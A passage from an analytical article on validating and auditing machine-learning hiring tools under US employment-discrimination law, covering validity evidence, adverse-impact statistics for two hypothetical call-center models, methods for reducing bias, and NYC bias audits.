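Lundquist made a related argument, drawing on the law professor Pauline Kim. Developers build these models by searching for variables that correlate with a job outcome, so offering that correlation as proof that the model is job-related is circular. For Kim, the more important question was "what does the correlation mean?" Lundquist added that a model with no theory behind it may be unstable when applicants differ from the employees it was trained on.

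The circularity argument is weaker when the model is tested on held-out data, because the model can fail that test. Lundquist also relied on a line in the 2003 SIOP Principles that predictors should have an "empirical, logical, or theoretical foundation". An employer could reply that a replicated correlation is an empirical foundation. But under the same passage, the employer should also give a rationale for each choice of predictor, and saying that a computer found the predictor does little to justify choosing it.

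Section 14B(5) of the Guidelines generally treats a procedure as related to the criterion if the correlation is statistically significant, and Section 14B does not require a psychological explanation. An employer with an opaque model and a good criterion therefore has a better argument under the Guidelines than under the Principles, although it would still have to describe the procedure.

Campion, a management professor at Purdue University, disputes that the models are opaque. He argues that machine learning can meet both the Guidelines and the Principles. Developers control the inputs, and most methods let them see the variables and their weights. He cites a model for scoring a customer service exercise that looked for words such as "apologize", "resolve" and "delivery". Neural networks are harder to inspect, but he says developers can still get descriptions of the features that matter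 and draw SHAP plots, which show how strongly each variable raises or lowers a score. He thinks a manager could understand even thousands of text variables in a couple of hours.

Campion says an organization should always insist on knowing what its tool measures, so he does not defend relying on an unexplained correlation. His position is close to Tippins's, and they differ mainly on how easy it is to find out what a tool measures. Campion's case is persuasive for simple text models but weaker for neural networks, because a plot can show that a phrase raised a score without showing why people who use it do better work. He also admits that published studies do not always report what their models measure in terms a layperson could interpret.

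A model that predicts biased ratings is a problem for both positions. Suppose supervisors rate women 0.3 points lower than men for the same work. The model learns to give lower scores to answers that resemble women's. Its scores still correlate with ratings in the test set because the same supervisors rated those agents too. The check for predictive bias can also show no bias, since women's scores and ratings are both too low. Job analysis does not solve the problem either, because it can establish that customer service matters without detecting that supervisors judge it unfairly.

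Inspecting the model might expose the bias if a few telling words carry a lot of weight, but not if the bias comes from thousands of small differences in style. Campion accepts that a model will reproduce bias in its data. He also wants researchers to start by assuming that past data are unbiased, even if groups differ. Section 14B(2) of the Guidelines takes the better approach, treating a difference in ratings as a reason to examine them more closely. The company could compare ratings with error rates, or have outside raters score recorded calls without knowing who the agents are.

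Tippins makes the stronger case, using the example of a model that learns only to pick out applicants who resemble "good" employees. If 80% of the good agents played team sports, the model may favor applicants who did, even though 80% of the poor agents, whom it was not trained on, may have played them too. Lundquist warned that a high-performing group may not be diverse, in which case its shared traits may reflect demographics more than skill. Campion's methods would show that the model favors applicants who played sports, which is useful to know, but they would not show that playing sports predicts performance.

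Such a model doesn't yet have a demonstrated correlation with performance. To look for one, the company would have to score both good and poor agents and compare the scores with independent ratings, which amounts to starting the criterion-related study from the beginning. The company also needs to check the label "good". Campion notes that when employers train models on past hiring decisions, those decisions may come from someone who skimmed 100 applications and picked a handful to interview.

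Tippins's position is hardest to defend when a model predicts a fair and important outcome, such as complaints resolved, in several new groups of employees. Rejecting the model only because nobody can explain it could leave the company with a worse method, such as an unstructured interview. Even then, the best reason to want an explanation is that it helps the company predict when the correlation will fail. For example, if the model gives higher scores for polite phrasing, it could stop being useful once every applicant uses a chatbot. Dunleavy advised in 2016 that companies look at both what a tool measures and the research behind it, but that advice doesn't cover cases where only the research is available.

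### What the validity studies have found

Much more research is available now than when Dunleavy told the EEOC he had seen little. Campion counted nearly 20 studies in leading journals since 2016. He reports that machine scores correlate with human ratings at around 0.60, about as well as human raters agree with one another. He also reports that machine scores predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests do, with a correlation of roughly 0.20 before statistical corrections and 0.40 after. The hypothetical 0.25 is therefore an ordinary result.

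His review is from 2025, but most of the research in it is older and mainly of historical interest for tools built on current language models. The largest collection, *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023), brought together six studies from working hiring systems. The first tested whether a model trained on some questions could score answers to others, using 7,017 responses from more than 6,000 applicants to over 50 organizations. Two trained experts rated each response on a five-point scale, and the model was meant to predict their combined rating. This design can show that a model reproduces expert judgment, but not that applicants the experts rated highly do better at work.

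Other studies in the collection did use work outcomes. According to Campion, three predicted supervisors' ratings of managers and technical professionals, and a fourth predicted turnover and performance among warehouse workers. Koenig and colleagues concluded that machine scoring was as accurate and reliable as human scoring and often improved validity. Many of them worked for assessment companies or for Amazon, which gave them both access to real hiring data and an interest in favorable results.

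The evidence is weaker for some products. Campion found that machine scores can match applicants' own answers to personality questionnaires, but that nobody had yet shown that those scores predict job performance. Analysing faces and tone of voice added little to prediction. He also expected a vendor's generic model to predict less well than one built for the employer, so a published coefficient for a custom model is a poor guide to how well an off-the-shelf product will predict performance.

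The highest recent validity figures come from *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026), published in March in *Consulting Psychology Journal*. The researchers used AI to analyse 33 million words that 15,000 leaders wrote in workplace simulations, and identified 38 competencies. They then scored three separate samples of leaders. Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, and criterion-related validity from 0.51 to 0.54.

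A correlation above 0.50 is more than double the uncorrected figure Campion gave, so it matters what the scores predicted. The abstract does not name the criterion, give the sizes of the three samples or say whether the coefficients were corrected. The result is remarkable if the criterion was later job performance, but much less surprising if it was an assessor's overall judgment of the same simulations. The AI's scores also covered a wider range than human assessors' scores did, which could help an employer tell similar candidates apart, provided the extra differences reflect ability and not noise. An employer that wanted to rely on the study would need the full details and, under Section 7B, would have to show that its own leaders do substantially the same work.

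## Comparing adverse impact and searching for alternatives

Even if an employer shows that its tool is job-related, it can still be expected to replace it if another tool would serve nearly as well with less adverse impact. The Uniform Guidelines and Title VII both contain a version of this rule, but they differ on who has to find the other tool and how good it has to be.

Under Section 3B of the Guidelines, an employer choosing between available procedures that are "substantially equally valid" should use the one with less adverse impact. It should also look for other ways of using the same procedure, such as a pass mark instead of a ranking. Once the employer has made a reasonable effort to find alternatives and shown that its procedure is valid, it can keep the procedure until the validity study is due for review. It should investigate again if someone shows it an alternative with less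 adverse impact and substantial evidence of validity for the same job.

Under Title VII, the plaintiff must find an alternative and show that the employer refuses to adopt it, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Finding one is hard from outside the company. King and Wang (2024) observed that few plaintiffs or their lawyers have a library of alternatives that might be equally valid and less discriminatory.

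In 2016, Dunleavy used the phrase "equally valid less adverse alternative". Read strictly, "equally" would let an employer reject any alternative whose validity coefficient was even 0.01 lower. The word "substantially" in the Guidelines allows a small loss of validity. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the law defines the requirement poorly, and the most restrictive approach demands an "equally effective" alternative. The Justice Department has since adopted that approach. Dunleavy was summarizing a legal test for a commission, so his wording is weak evidence of how large a loss he would accept.

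### Two tools for the same job

Suppose the call center company has two versions of its model. Tool A, from the validity study, has a correlation of 0.25 between scores and rated performance. Tool B uses fewer of the phrases in applicants' answers, and its correlation among the same 200 held-out agents is 0.23. Before using either, the company scores last year's 600 White and 400 Black applicants with both tools and works out who would have filled the 250 places under each.

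| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with rated performance | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| White applicants selected | 180 of 600 (30%) | 162 of 600 (27%) |
| Black applicants selected | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 88 of 400 (22%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| z | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The ratio for Tool A is 0.175 / 0.30 = 0.58, well below four-fifths. For Tool B it is 0.22 / 0.27 = 0.81, just above. The z statistic measures whether chance could explain the difference in rates. It divides that difference by the amount of variation to expect if race made no difference:

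z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two groups' selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall rate, 250 / 1,000 = 0.25. The denominator is about 0.028 for both tools. Tool A's z is 0.125 / 0.028, or about 4.5, and Tool B's is 0.05 / 0.028, or about 1.8. The usual threshold is 1.96, so Tool A fails both tests and Tool B passes both.

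However, Tool B barely passes. If it had selected 164 White applicants and 86 Black applicants instead of 88, its ratio would have been 0.79 and its z 2.1, and it would have failed both tests.

The two tests can also disagree in a larger sample. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, Tool B's z would be 5.7. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) notes that both measures are still widely used, despite the disadvantages of using them separately or together.

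This is why specialists also ask about practical significance. Dunleavy wrote a chapter on the subject with Fred Oswald and Amy Shaw. According to Ruland's *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors cited the chapter in its guidance. The office considers both statistical significance and whether a disparity reflects "meaningful harm to the disfavored group".

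One way to describe the harm is to count jobs. If both groups had the same selection rate, 100 Black applicants would get jobs. Tool A selects 30 fewer than that, and Tool B selects 12 fewer.

*Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact* recommends not counting small effects as adverse impact, even when they are statistically significant. One measure it suggests is the percentage of variance explained. By that measure, race accounts for only 2% of the variation in who gets a place under Tool A. However, the company considers Tool A's scores good enough to hire on, though they account for only about 6% of the variation in performance ratings. An employer can't fairly use a generous measure for validity and a strict one for impact.

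Tobia reports in *Disparate Statistics* that federal appeals courts, too, are split on whether a small impact is legally insignificant. With no agreed cutoff, an analyst should report the ratio, the significance test and the number of jobs together.

The tool may also be only one stage of hiring. Under Section 4C of the Guidelines, agencies usually don't pursue a single component if the whole process for the job has no adverse impact, so an agency might not pursue Tool A if later interviews offset its effect. Those interviews would not protect the company from a private lawsuit, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is no defense for a discriminatory component.

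### Whether 0.23 is close enough to 0.25

The company can't statistically distinguish the two tools' validities. If the tools' scores correlate with each other at 0.90, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.04 in Tool B's favor to 0.08 in Tool A's. This does not prove that the tools are equal, because with only 50 agents in the study, almost any two tools would look the same.

If the validity estimates are exactly right, the company would lose little by choosing Tool B. When an employer hires the top quarter of applicants and scores follow a bell curve, the people it hires score about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on average. Multiplying that by each tool's validity gives their expected performance, which is 0.32 standard deviations above average for Tool A and 0.29 for Tool B. If the standard deviation of ratings is 0.6 points on a five-point scale, the average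 hire would rate about 0.015 points lower under Tool B, and 18 more Black applicants would get jobs. The Guidelines give no number for "substantially equally valid", but this difference seems clearly small enough to qualify.

Suppose a third tool has almost no adverse impact but a validity of 0.15. The average hire would rate about 0.08 points lower than under Tool A, five times the loss with Tool B. An employer could reasonably say that this tool is not substantially equal to Tool A.

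That answer might not be enough in New Jersey. In *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, Dunleavy's DCI colleagues Allen and Timko explain that under the state's new rules a plaintiff can win with a less discriminatory alternative even if it is not equally effective. Their summary gives no limit on how much effectiveness an employer must give up, and that limit is likely to be the main dispute in any case about the third tool.

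Allen and Timko write that California's 2025 amendments, by contrast, require the employer to show that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same objective, and allow it to cite its own anti-bias testing in its defense. They also report that both states have adopted the Uniform Guidelines. Employers there would still have a reason to follow Section 3B if the EEOC rescinds the federal version.

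### Generating many versions of a model

Developing an alternative to a conventional test is slow because someone has to write and try out new questions. By contrast, a developer can retrain a machine learning model many times on the same data with different inputs or settings, producing versions that predict about equally well but select different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build many equally accurate models and then choose one with less disparate impact.

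*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* concludes that if better versions almost always exist, it makes little sense to expect a plaintiff to look for them. The developer already compares models for accuracy, and comparing their impact at the same time adds little work. The argument is particularly strong for AI tools because a plaintiff usually has neither the training data nor the code.

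Section 3B sensibly limits this search to a reasonable effort. Without a limit, an employer might object that the search would never end, because a plaintiff could always suggest another version, even after the employer had compared 200. A company could meet the standard by deciding in advance how many versions it will compare and keeping the results.

The company should also expect some of the improvement to be luck. Tool B's ratio of 0.81 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.02, so the best of 200 versions on one set of applicants will probably look worse on the next. The company can check that version on applicants from another year. This is easier than rechecking validity because it requires only the applicants' scores and groups, not their later performance.

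It is also safer to choose between versions before anyone's job depends on the result. In *Ricci*, where candidates had already taken the exam, the U.S. Supreme Court required an employer to have a strong basis in evidence before taking race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability. A company that compares models on last year's applicants does not deprive anyone of a place they have already earned.

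### Ways to reduce the difference

**Dropping inputs.** The best inputs to remove are those that measure something other than the skill being assessed. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of methods for reducing algorithmic bias, gives the example of a structured interview meant to assess what people say. Scoring their facial expressions or tone of voice adds irrelevant information. Automatic transcription causes a related problem because it is less accurate for Black speakers and people with accents. Fixing errors like these could both reduce group differences and improve validity.

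Removing an input that predicts performance will usually lower validity somewhat. It may not reduce the difference between groups much, because the remaining inputs can carry the same information about race.

**Changing the criterion.** Hickman and colleagues report that a model's adverse impact rises in proportion to the group differences in the criterion, the outcome it learns to predict. If supervisors rate Black agents too harshly, the company could train its model on complaints resolved instead of supervisor ratings. The outcome still has to matter to the job, and the company can't choose it simply because the groups score alike on it.

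An employer with several goals can also change how much weight each predictor gets. In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe earlier research in which this approach as much as doubled the proportion of minority hires without lowering expected performance. They built an online tool that balances three goals at once, such as validity, group differences and cost. Including cost is useful because the Justice Department would consider it when deciding whether an alternative is equally effective.

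**Reweighting the training data.** A developer can add extra copies of successful minority applicants to the training data, so that the model no longer learns from unequal success rates. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,501 applicants to a service company. Their models used recorded interviews and questionnaires to predict whether the company had passed each person to the next stage. For the most accurate model, equalizing the success rates raised the Black–White ratio from 0.72 to 0.75 and the Hispanic–White ratio from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 69.3%.

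These gains are small, and the model would still fail the four-fifths rule. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because "accuracy" here meant agreement with the company's past decisions, which had adverse impact themselves. The study had no data on job performance, so it can't show whether validity fell.

**Adjusting scores.** Title VII, as quoted on Mondaq, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The company therefore can't add five points to every Black applicant's score or take the top quarter of each group. Congress added the ban in 1991, and the Labor Department then announced that it would stop "race norming" its General Aptitude Test Battery.

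Developers have looked for a way around this by using race only during training. The algorithm receives a penalty whenever its selections fall below a target ratio, and the finished model never sees an applicant's race. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a model, if it makes the best possible trade between performance and impact, ranks applicants by:

f(x) = E(Y | X = x) + λ · Pr(G = 1 | X = x)

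The first term is the expected performance (*Y*) of someone with that applicant's inputs (*x*). The second is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to the minority group (*G* = 1), multiplied by λ, which grows as the target gets stricter. In effect, the model predicts each applicant's race and gives more credit to those more likely to be in the minority group.

For example, one applicant has an expected rating of 3.4 and a 20% probability of being Black. Another has an expected rating of 3.3 and a 70% probability of being Black. If λ is 0.3, their scores become 3.46 and 3.51, and the second applicant moves ahead of the first.

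The extra credit is larger, on average, for minority applicants, so their scores overstate their performance compared with other applicants' scores. This is predictive bias, and it occurs even if every input is free of it, except when λ is zero or the inputs reveal nothing about group membership. In both of those cases, the ordinary model would already have met the target. The proof assumes a flexible model and plenty of representative data, but the researchers also found significant predictive bias in about 90% of 4,320 simulations with ordinary amounts of data.

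The guessing can also hurt some of the minority applicants it is meant to help. A Black applicant whose answers resemble those of White applicants gets little extra credit and can lose a place to someone else. In one set of simulations with a target ratio of 0.7 or more, over 20% of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected lost their places. Raising the target from 0.3 to 0.7 also reduced validity from 0.48 to 0.37.

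A rejected applicant could argue that a score built partly on a guess about race is an adjustment "on the basis of race", even though nobody entered the applicant's race. That makes this method legally riskier than dropping a faulty input.

However, the proof assumes that performance is measured accurately. If supervisors underrate Black agents, a model that "overpredicts" their ratings may reflect their actual performance better than the ratings do.

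The proof is mostly compatible with model multiplicity when a model is far from perfect, even though it seems to imply that reducing adverse impact must make predictions less accurate. With unlimited data, there would be one best prediction for each applicant, and any change to it would reduce accuracy. A company with 800 training examples and a validity of 0.25 is nowhere near that point, so it may well find a version of its model with less adverse impact and no measurable loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that machine learning is unlikely to solve adverse impact but may bring incremental improvements, and Tool B is one such improvement.

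### What bias audits and pooled figures leave out

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool no more than a year before using it, and to publish a summary. The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool accepts or rejects people, the audit reports each group's selection rate and the ratio of that rate to the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the audit reports the share of each group scoring above the overall median.

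An audit that compares groups at the median score can miss a larger difference near the top. If scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, the audit ratio would be about 0.71 for Tool A and 0.88 for Tool B. The company hires only the top quarter, where the ratios are 0.58 for Tool A and 0.81 for Tool B.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't compare scores with job performance, so it provides no evidence of validity. It also covers only the tool in use, so a company could have Tool A audited every year without mentioning that Tool B exists.

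The city also lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed what can go wrong when an analyst merges such data. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games.

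Across all positions combined, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above four-fifths, and every other group also passed. The researchers then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They corrected for the number of tests, since some would fail by chance. Among the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

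Bommasani and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an extreme case. If a vendor recommended only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs, the combined rates could look equal. The Guidelines call for measuring impact job by job, so the figures for each job are the relevant ones. The researchers think they undercounted the problem, because about 60% of applicants gave no race and many positions had too few who did.

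Some models had adverse impact in use even though the vendor had tried to remove bias from each one. An earlier study funded by the vendor found that the seven models it inspected were trained with constraints against adverse impact. The later study does not establish why some models still had adverse impact, but a model can meet a target on its training data and miss it when different people apply.

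The data are several years old and cover one vendor's games, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often language models that read résumés have adverse impact. The case against pooling applies to any tool a vendor sells for many jobs.

The study doesn't answer Dunleavy's second and third questions. The researchers had no measure of whether recommended applicants did better work. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, because they didn't see how the vendor developed its models or what other versions it could have built at a similar cost. Under Section 15B(9) of the Guidelines, employers should document the alternatives they investigated. For an AI tool, that record should include the versions the developer rejected, with the validity and selection rates of each.
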